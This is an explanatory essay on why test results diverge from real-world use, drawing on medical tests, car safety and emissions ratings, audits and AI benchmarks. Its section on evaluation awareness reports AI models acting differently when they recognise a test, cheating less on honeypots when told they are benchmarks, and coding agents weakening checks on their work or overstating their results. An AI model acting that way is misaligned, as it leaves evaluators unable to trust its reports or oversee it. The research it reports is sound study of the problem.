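Researchers choose the tasks in a trial but not in ordinary use, so the most complete way to measure the gap between testing and use is to compare a published test result with records of what the system did after release, such as crash reports, clinic logs or stored conversations. This comparison captures every difference between the two at once, including those nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show which ones mattered. It is fair only if the systems are similar and failures are counted the same way in both.

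### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) argued that many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after a promising start partly because the early studies included too narrow a range, or spectrum, of sick and healthy people. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that many bowel cancers release. Such a test looks good if researchers compare people who have advanced cancer with people in good health. But doctors need it for people with vague symptoms, who may have a small early tumour or some other bowel disease.

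Two figures usually describe a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both depend on the mix of patients. Suppose a test flags 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones (invented figures). A study of advanced cancers alone will give a sensitivity of 95%. In a clinic where 70% of the cancers are early, the sensitivity will be

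$$0.70 \times 50\% + 0.30 \times 95\% = 63.5\%$$

The test missed 5% of cancers in the study but 36.5% in the clinic, because the cancers in the study were at stages that are easier to detect.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) estimated the size of the effect in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*. They examined 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Some studies had recruited known patients and a separate group of people without the disease, while others had tested the people who came to a clinic. The researchers compared these designs using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

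$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}}{(1 - \text{sensitivity})(1 - \text{specificity})}$$

Studies with separate groups gave a diagnostic odds ratio about three times as high. If a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, its ratio is 16, and three times that, 48, corresponds to about 87% for both. A doctor who relied on the study with the higher ratio would expect an error rate of about 13%, but the actual rate would be 20%. Lijmer and colleagues compared different studies, so other differences between those studies may account for part of the effect.

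### Pedestrian braking in crash records

Pedestrian AEB improved very quickly by the standard of the daylight rating that IIHS introduced in 2019. IIHS reports that three in five of the vehicles it tested at the time offered the feature and one in five earned the top rating. Two years later, nearly nine in ten offered it, and nearly half of the systems tested earned the top rating.

In February 2022 the institute published a study by Jessica Cicchino, its vice president of research, of nearly 1,500 crashes with pedestrians that police had recorded. They involved cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cicchino compared identical models with and without pedestrian AEB, and adjusted for the quality of the headlights and for the age, gender and other characteristics of the drivers. The benefit of the system is the share of crashes that it removed:

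$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{crash rate with AEB}}{\text{crash rate without AEB}}$$

The results below the first two rows come from the nearly 650 crashes with detailed records, and they compare odds instead of rates.

| Pedestrian crashes | Reduction with pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|
| All | 27% |
| With injuries | 30% |
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
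| Night, no street lighting | None |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | None |
| Car turning | None |

The daylight test left out both lit and unlit roads at night, but only the omission of unlit roads made it misleading to buyers. Under street lights, the systems prevented about the same share of crashes as they did by day.

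Besides darkness, the daylight test left out turning cars and anything close to highway speed. Its three scenarios were an adult crossing, an adult walking along the road and a child darting out. Many roads without street lights have high speed limits, so part of the apparent effect of darkness in the crash records could be an effect of speed. Only a fraction of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so a modest benefit there could have gone unnoticed.

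IIHS put eight small SUVs through its standard pedestrian track test in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. Excluding one car that relied on radar alone, performance fell enough to take a typical car from the top rating to the second with high beams, and to the third with low beams. The speeds were the same as in the daylight test, so speed cannot explain the drop.

The track tests also showed how hard it would be to predict which cars do well at night. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos performed the same in the dark as in daylight, but it had been the worst of the eight cars in daylight. The two cars that did worst on low beams, the Honda CR-V and the Volvo XC40, both had headlights with the institute's top rating. The Toyota C-HR beat every other car on low beams even when it had poor headlights.

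In March 2022 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, asked NHTSA to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark, citing the C-HR as proof that manufacturers could build it. IIHS introduced its own night rating in August, giving four of the first 23 vehicles "superior", seven "advanced", eight "basic" and four no credit. The Nissan Pathfinder was the only vehicle that avoided the dummy in every scenario with both low and high beams, while the Nissan Altima got no credit.

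The night rating added darkness, the most important missing condition, but not the other conditions in Cicchino's results. The car never turns in these tests, and the fastest runs are at 37 mph, so a car can earn the top rating without showing that it can brake for a pedestrian on a 50 mph road.

Later crash records show that newer systems are better at avoiding other cars. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers and NHTSA pool data, reported in 2025 that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian AEB cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. Because that figure is an average, it doesn't show whether recent cars do better on unlit roads. The best sign that they do is still the improvement in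 AAA's night track tests between 2019 and 2025.

A crash study also cannot measure r(c), the failure rate per encounter. Drivers avoid most pedestrians without help, so crash records contain only the encounters that went badly, including some that no braking system could have prevented. A 32% reduction in daylight crashes therefore doesn't mean that the brakes failed in the other 68% of cases.

### Photographs the software refused to read

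Software that performs well in tests can also fail to give a result in use. Google developed software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. In earlier studies, its sensitivity and specificity were above 90%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its introduction in 11 Thai clinics. During the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the software rejected 393 of them (21%) as too poor in quality to assess.

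Bright screening rooms were a large part of the reason. A camera gets a clearer picture when the pupil is wide, which usually requires a dark room, but staff could darken the screening room at only two of the 11 clinics. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the software ran on a remote server, but neither problem was related to how well the software recognises disease.

An accuracy figure that covers only the accepted photographs leaves out these cases. If the software were right about 90% of the photographs it accepted (an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic), only about 71% of all the photographs would have led to a correct result:

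$$\frac{1{,}838 - 393}{1{,}838} \times 0.90 \approx 0.71$$

The 21% is the share of photographs the software rejected, not the share it misdiagnosed, and refusing to read a blurred photograph is safer than guessing. But the clinics had to refer patients with rejected photographs to a specialist, and some of those patients would have had to travel and take time off work even though their eyes were healthy. A refusal is a failure if the clinic bought the software to spare patients that journey.

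### Fakes that had already fooled people

Researchers can also rebuild a benchmark from material that people encountered in ordinary life. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) did this for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video and audio made with AI. Their benchmark, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, consists of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The items come from social media and from submissions to a detection service during 2024, and they cover 88 websites and 52 languages.

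The researchers then ran openly available detectors that had done well on older benchmarks. They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the older benchmarks. Commercial detectors and detectors with further training on the new material did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

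The drop has at least two possible explanations. The fakes from 2024 were made with newer tools than the fakes in the older benchmarks, so the detectors may have been out of date. The new items had also passed through real websites, which compress and crop uploads. A developer could fix the first problem by training on recent fakes, but would have to keep doing it.

The new benchmark isn't a random sample of what people see, because people mostly send a detection service the items they are unsure about. Obvious fakes and obviously genuine clips are probably rarer in it than on social media, which would make it harder than ordinary use. But it would also be missing any fakes so good that nobody suspected them. The results are good evidence that the older benchmarks were too easy, but a poor estimate of how often a detector fails in ordinary use.

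### AI agents that did worse in the test

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction among its agents. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that all six models they studied succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in production, meaning real use by customers or staff. The evaluations consist of long tasks in which the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. The researchers compared these with decisions in production that depended on a similar distinction.

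The test-use gap here is negative by the definition used for cars, so someone who read only the safety results would think the agents behaved worse than they do in use. The finding depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets of decisions. If the restrictions in the tests were subtler than those the agents usually meet in use, the agents would succeed less often in the tests, whatever they believed about the tests.

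A second experiment avoids this difficulty by leaving the tasks unchanged. Hsu and Arnesen told the agents that they were being evaluated, and this did not significantly affect their success. Success rose substantially when the agents were told the correct purpose of the evaluation and fell substantially when they were told a wrong one. The models with the largest gaps also most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

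In a hypothetical case, an agent clearing old files from a server finds a folder marked "do not delete". If it interprets the task as a test of whether it respects restrictions, it will probably leave the folder alone. If it interprets the task as a test of whether it can finish a difficult job, it may treat the label as an obstacle to get past. In real use there is no test to interpret, and the agent may simply follow the label.

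The experiment shows that a mistaken idea of the purpose can lower the score. It doesn't show how much of the original gap came from such mistakes, because the models that guess wrong may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Tests that collect difficult cases have a related weakness. OpenAI has long reported results on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well these results predicted whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. Where the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prediction was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Readers don't expect a stress test to give the real failure rate, but they do tend to assume that a model with a better score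 will misbehave less.

OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after several incidents and built adversarial tests from the failures. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Methods for finding out whether a model recognises a test don't always give the same result. The simplest is to show a model some transcripts and ask which came from tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that leading models do this better than chance, but that the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline.

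Researchers can also search a model's answers and reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often these remarks appear in safety evaluations and in real traffic, and treats a higher rate in the evaluations as a sign that the tests are contrived. The report warns that a model can recognize a test without saying so. It also predicts more such remarks in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, because the model may point out what the user is trying to do, which may be a good habit.

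The third approach is to look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts using only the model's internal activity. In all six models, the best probe had an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Test prompts may differ from real ones in subject or style, so the probe could be picking up those differences rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

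A model can treat a task as a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data that a piece of code expects) only during evaluations. The hints therefore show when the model is treating a task as a test. Researchers found cases in which it wrote the hints without mentioning that it was being evaluated.

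A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings, such as a fake-looking file system. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tells the two apart using records of the institute's own staff working with a coding agent. An odd request that raises suspicion in a test will also raise it in real use, so the test remains a fair guide if such requests are equally common in both. Odd surroundings are a more serious fault because real users don't work in them.

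### What awareness does to the result

Recognising a test often makes a model behave better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often a model took covert actions, and in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. But the size and direction of the effect vary between models, so a developer cannot correct for it with a single adjustment.

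One reason for the variation is what the model thinks the test measures. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a collection of prompts used to test safeguards. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A count of how often the model mentioned a test would have combined these two cases.

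A recent result appears to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation changes little. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task built to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

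The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the model reads in that line that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is also a strong hint about the purpose. The finding is also a single result from a couple of days' work, on the change that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Fable 5.2's other results are more worrying for anyone who relies on such tests. Across a benchmark of honeypots, it cheated about 10% of the time, roughly a third as often as the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. It then cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw that peralice had not planted. A single task can't establish a rate, but this result is what we would expect if the model had learnt to recognise honeypots rather than to stop cheating.

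cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour.

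The missing estimate matters a good deal. Suppose auditors saw misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% in which the model did not seem aware of a test (the 2% is invented). If the other 43% would have gone the same way without the awareness, the true rate is

$$\frac{2\%}{0.57} \approx 3.5\%$$

But the model might have recognised as tests exactly the situations in which it would otherwise have been likely to misbehave. In the worst case, it would have misbehaved in all of them, and the true rate would be 45%. The share of transcripts that show awareness of the test can't narrow that range. Auditors would have to rerun the same situations with the awareness suppressed, or with the clues removed, and compare the results.

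Some evaluators have decided their results are no longer usable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the field as a whole in the *International AI Safety Report*, writing that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Hsu and Arnesen's finding nine months later is compatible with this, because an "evaluation gap" can run in either direction. An agent that does worse in a test of good conduct than in use looks more dangerous than it is.

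### Whose use, and who counts the failures

In comparisons with records of use, unlike in controlled experiments, almost everything can differ between the two sides. People who paid extra for a car with AEB may drive more carefully than people who didn't. Cicchino could adjust for their age and gender, but not easily for how careful they were. If careful buyers account for part of the 27%, the true benefit is smaller. Differences between buyers would not so easily explain the contrast between lit and unlit roads, since the same buyers drive on both.

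The choice of users can matter more than the choice between test and use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, applied the same two automatic judges to two collections of real sessions with coding agents. One was SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the other came from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. These are the shares of sessions with severe misconduct:

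| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening checks on the agent's work without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstating what the agent had achieved | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Each percentage is based on more than 3,600 sessions, so chance cannot explain the difference. The users, their projects and the models they chose probably all contributed. Both collections come from real use, yet a laboratory test with a failure rate of 1% would look too easy compared with the first and too hard compared with the second.

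Differences in marking can create or hide a gap as well. A test usually has a known right answer, while real conversations have none, so researchers tend to rely on another model to judge them. Such a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity, just like a blood test. If f is the true failure rate, the judge will report

$$f_{\text{measured}} = \text{sensitivity} \times f + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - f)$$

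A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers will give a failure rate of 27.7% in a stress test where the true rate is 30%, which is close enough for most purposes. In ordinary use, where the true rate might be 0.1%, the same judge will give a rate of about 1.1%, eleven times too high, and nearly all of the flagged conversations will be false alarms. Using the same judge for both is therefore not enough to make the rates comparable when failures are common in the test and rare in use. To address this, Zhang refined the judges' instructions specifically to avoid false alarms about severe cases.

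Rates of misbehaviour in real use also change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour often varied more while one ChatGPT model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's instructions, and some from changes in what people were asking about. The gap between test results and real use could therefore differ depending on which period of traffic is compared.

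Many failures are never recorded. If a car automatically brakes to walking pace before hitting a pedestrian, the driver may not call the police, and the crash is then missing from the statistics even though the braking did not prevent it. A nurse sees immediately when software rejects a photograph, but a missed case of eye disease may not be discovered for years. Someone who rests at home because of a chatbot's bad advice has no reason to tell the chatbot's maker.

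Privacy rules can remove some of the most important cases from studies of real use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything outside developers had built on the models. People may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, such as those about their health or state of mind, and a wrong answer to one of those could do more harm than most of the errors in the data.

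## Why test conditions stay favourable

A test can stay easier than real use for decades without anyone wishing to mislead the public. Testers need repeatable, affordable and comparable results, so they tend to choose conditions such as dry tracks and tidy prompts. But a good score also brings some people money or permission to sell, which gives them a reason to resist a harder test. Both motives often favour the same test, so they are hard to tell apart. The best measurements of the self-interested motive come from outside AI, in records of car emissions and an experiment with factory audits.

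### Repeatable, cheap and comparable

Euro NCAP tests some cars at HORIBA MIRA, an English test track. In one test, the car follows another vehicle, which suddenly changes lane and reveals an obstacle such as a motorcycle. A robot steers the vehicle in front because no human driver changes lane exactly the same way twice. As an engineer explains in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, the team could then run the test a hundred times and know that any difference came from the car. This repeatability makes the test good for comparing how well two cars brake, but a poor guide to how often either will fail on an ordinary road.

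Test conditions are narrow because testers need to repeat tests and compare results. They are also easy because the conditions that testers find hard to reproduce, such as spray, glare and moving shadows, are often the ones that confuse a car's sensors. Euro NCAP could in principle test every car in the same heavy rain, but nobody can easily make the same heavy rain twice, whereas a dry road needs little more than a rule against testing in rain.

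Unlike many difficult conditions, darkness is easy to repeat, because it comes every evening and testers can check it with a light meter. Repeatability therefore can't explain why IIHS rated pedestrian braking only in daylight until 2022. Cost may explain part of it, because each added condition multiplies the number of runs. Testers have to leave some conditions out, and leaving out the difficult ones causes them the least trouble.

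Tests of language models face the same pressures. A program can mark a multiple-choice question almost for free, while a trial like the Oxford one is slow and needs many participants. Developers also have a good reason to keep an old set of questions, even one known to be too easy, because it lets them compare this year's model with last year's. That comparison becomes much less useful if the questions change to keep up with what people ask.

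### What American law requires of a vehicle test

NHTSA also has a legal reason. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires every vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court held that an objective test must give identical results whenever testers duplicate its conditions exactly, and that whether a car passes must depend on instrument readings rather than opinion. The court sent part of a crash-protection standard back to NHTSA because the agency had not specified the test dummy closely enough.

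This strictness protects manufacturers, which certify their own cars in the United States. A company has to be able to find out whether a car complies before selling it. If the result depended on the size of the raindrops, the company could test carefully, pass, and still face a recall when NHTSA repeated the test in different rain.

The objectivity requirement makes rain difficult to include, but it doesn't require easy tests. The American night tests, at 0.2 lux or less, are both objective and hard. NHTSA could also specify a wet road by water depth and surface grip if it had a method that different laboratories could reproduce.

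The word "practicable" affects a test's difficulty more directly, because a court may strike down a standard that manufacturers can't meet at a reasonable cost. When NHTSA proposed delaying its emergency braking standard, it used poor results at high speed and in low light as a reason to postpone the requirement to do well in those conditions. The argument may be sound, since a rule that no manufacturer can meet saves nobody. But while the delay lasts, buyers have no legal assurance about how cars perform in the conditions where they did worst.

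### European fuel consumption since 2001

European fuel figures provide the longest record of test results diverging from real use. Since 2009, the European Union has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. A manufacturer therefore gains from anything that lowers the laboratory figure, even if it does not lower emissions on the road.

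The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the difference for years. Its latest study, by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, uses two kinds of road data. One is fuel logs that German drivers enter on a website, Spritmonitor.de. The other is the fuel meters that all new cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021. The gap here is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official figure, not a difference between failure rates. These are the averages for petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that drivers can't plug in:

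| Year of registration | Official test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' logs | 37% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' logs | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' logs | 8% |
| 2021 | New | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Fuel meters | 19% |

The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began to replace the New European Driving Cycle in 2017. Most of the apparent jump in the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption, from 8% in 2018 to 18% in 2021, comes from a change in data source, since drivers' logs still showed a gap of only about 12% for 2023. The logs come mainly from private cars, while company cars, which tend to have larger gaps, make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe. In both datasets, the gap has grown slowly under the new test.

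The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) has similar figures. It estimates that the gap under the old test was around 40% by 2017 and that the new test roughly halved it. For cars registered in 2021, the Commission found gaps of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, or 21.2% for the two together. The combined figure is higher than the ICCT's 18% for the same year, probably because the Commission had data on only 7% of the new cars, and those were heavier than average.

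Part of the gap has an innocent cause, since a laboratory can't reproduce everything that affects fuel use on the road. The Commission had expected a gap of about 16% under the new test for this reason. But an unrealistic test with fixed rules would tend to give a fairly steady gap. The gap grew from 4% to 37% while the test stayed the same, which suggests that cars were changing in ways that helped more in the laboratory than on the road.

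Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, attribute the gap's growth to gaming. Reynaert told the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases that a gap of about 10% in 2004 was normal, and that it grew because manufacturers exploited loopholes after 2007, when the EU announced a target of 130 grams per kilometre. He saw the increase among all the manufacturers in his data, including those not involved in emissions scandals.

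The timing only partly supports this explanation, because the gap was already growing before the target was in place, though it grew faster afterwards. Figures in ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier edition of the study, imply a gap of about 18% for cars built in 2009. The gap therefore rose by about 14 points in the eight years to 2009 and by another 19 points in the seven years to 2016. Some fuel-saving technology may also work better in the laboratory without anyone having planned it, such as engines that switch off during long simulated stops.

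The two figures for 2018 isolate the effect of the test better. They compare the road emissions of cars registered that year with official values from the old and new test procedures, and the gap falls from 30% under the old procedure to 8% under the new one. Drivers and traffic can't explain this difference, because only the official value changes. The comparison shows how much the test procedure matters, but not whether manufacturers exploited it, since the old procedure could have been too easy even if none of them had tried to.

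Much of the reduction in official car emissions did not occur on the road. Between 2009 and 2022, official emissions from combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5%, while their road emissions fell by 5.8%. Díaz and colleagues found that between 2018 and 2023, excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%.

Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that car buyers often have little to gain from a stricter test, even though they pay for the extra fuel when a manufacturer games a lenient one. The manufacturer saves the cost of really improving the car and passes part of the saving on in a lower price. Over a wide range of assumptions, buyers were better off as a result, even when they believed the official figure. The harm falls on everyone affected by the additional emissions, who have no say in the sale.

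### Plug-in hybrids and the guess about charging

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have a battery that drivers can charge from the mains as well as a combustion engine. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes. An official formula then combines them using u, the share of driving that the rules assume will happen in battery mode:

$$E_{\text{official}} = u\,E_{\text{battery}} + (1-u)\,E_{\text{engine}}$$

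Regulators call u the utility factor. It is an assumed mix of conditions, the p(c) in the test-use gap, and the official emissions figure depends heavily on it. A hypothetical car that emits nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km with its engine would have an official figure of 24 g/km if the rules assume 85% battery driving, but 120 g/km if they assume 25%.

Díaz and colleagues found that road emissions from plug-in hybrids exceeded the official figures by 265% for cars registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023. The European Environment Agency has since published meter data for 9.9 million cars and vans. Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, analysed the newest plug-in hybrids in that data. It reported in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that those registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, against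 an official 24 g/km. That was only 14% less than ordinary combustion cars, which emitted 169 g/km.

The main reason is that people drive on the battery much less than the formula assumes. The engine can also start in battery mode when the electric motor isn't strong enough, and T&E's *Still smoking* attributes much of the recent growth in the gap to heavy, powerful cars with weak electric motors. The formula adds to the gap by assuming more battery driving for cars with a longer electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in.

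These assumptions are worth a great deal of money. LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, a blogger's analysis, explains that a manufacturer whose average exceeds its limit pays €95 per gram for every new car it registers. Imagine a manufacturer that sells a million cars a year, a tenth of them typical plug-in hybrids, and only just meets its limit. If the EU counted those hybrids at 145 g/km instead of 24 and left the limit alone, the average would rise by 12.1 g/km:

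$$12.1 \times €95 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx €1.15\text{ billion a year}$$

The EU has never planned a correction that large. In 2025, it lowered the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on battery power, and it planned to lower that share again for newly approved models from November 29, 2026. T&E reports that the manufacturers' association, ACEA, lobbied to cancel the second step. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that on November 28 the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 values for long-range plug-in hybrids until 2030. LeRaffl writes that "long-range" means at least 80 km and that a committee will vote on the proposal on December 8.

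The Commission's stated reasons were continuity, consistency and less paperwork for manufacturers. Like repeatability and comparability, these motives don't require bad faith, and a company does need stable rules to plan a car. But the usual excuse for an unrealistic test, that measuring real use is too expensive, no longer applies because the meters already measure it. The lobbying and the proposal came just when good data had become available, which suggests that lack of data was not the main obstacle. The timing does not prove that the lobbying caused the proposal.

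T&E argues that the corrections work. Among models that manufacturers upgraded after the 2025 change, a longer electric range offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions that the change caused. The longer range could make the cars cleaner or only suit them better to the formula, depending on whether their owners charge them. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT in Europe, is less optimistic. In electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), he says that official figures remain inaccurate even after the 2025 correction and that new models emit more than older ones.

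### Auditors in Gujarat

The fuel record shows what happened while incentives were strong, but nobody could rerun the same years with weaker ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by changing pollution auditors' incentives at random.

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards on paper included a limit of three years in a row with the same factory and the loss of certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while visiting a typical textile factory three times and analysing the samples would have cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they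 reported.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
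| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | An unannounced second measurement for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for the more accurate auditors, in the second year |

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the reported values were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

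Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so differences between auditors can't explain it. These firms measured more honestly when the factory neither chose nor paid them and someone might check their work.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from accurate readings because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for serious violations.

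Some of the 29% of readings described as false may have been accurate when they were taken. Factories under both systems knew in advance when the auditor would come, but not when the re-check would take place. A factory could have run its filters on audit day and switched them off afterwards, which would have produced an honest reading under favourable conditions and a worse re-check. However, the low prices and the cluster of values just under the limit suggest that most of the false readings were invented. Advance notice also can't explain the difference between the two groups, because both had it.

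Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks. They think the parts depended on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying the auditor on the side, and re-checks alone would leave auditors competing to be lenient. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

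### Who controls the tests of frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer usually chooses most of the safety evaluations, has its own staff run them, pays for them and publishes the results alongside the model. This gives the developer more control over its evaluations than factories in Gujarat had over their audits, because the factories had to hire outside auditors.

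Outside evaluators test some models before release, but the developer chooses the evaluators, even where the European Commission's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation. The Code suggests giving them access for at least 20 business days, which is enough time to run a large set of prompts but less than the Oxford medical trial took to collect its answers. Short access therefore favours quick automatic tests, even if nobody intends to exclude real users.

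METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. In its report on GPT-5 that August, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so its position differs from the Gujarat auditors'. It still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason not to offend the developer. It is unknown whether this has softened any report.

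The US Government Accountability Office needed no permission for its covert chatbot tests, but it could run them only after the products were on sale.

Benchmarks have even fewer safeguards. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, contrast them with university entrance exams, which have supervisors, identity checks and appeals. An AI developer can often submit as many times as it likes and report only the tasks on which its model did well, without breaking any rule. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, claim that some researchers design tests to make their own models look better. Neither article measures how often these practices occur, and both promote alternatives that their writers are building.

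### Picking the best of 27 attempts

The evidence is better for one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, which the technology press and AI companies follow closely. Because the requests come from real people, the Arena's conditions are arguably more realistic than those of most benchmarks.

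In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena contests and 243 models. They found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Between January and March 2025, Google had ten and academic laboratories had none.

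Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. For N versions with measured scores s₁ to s_N, all with the same expected score,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s_1,\dots,s_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[s_1] \quad \text{when } N \geq 2$$

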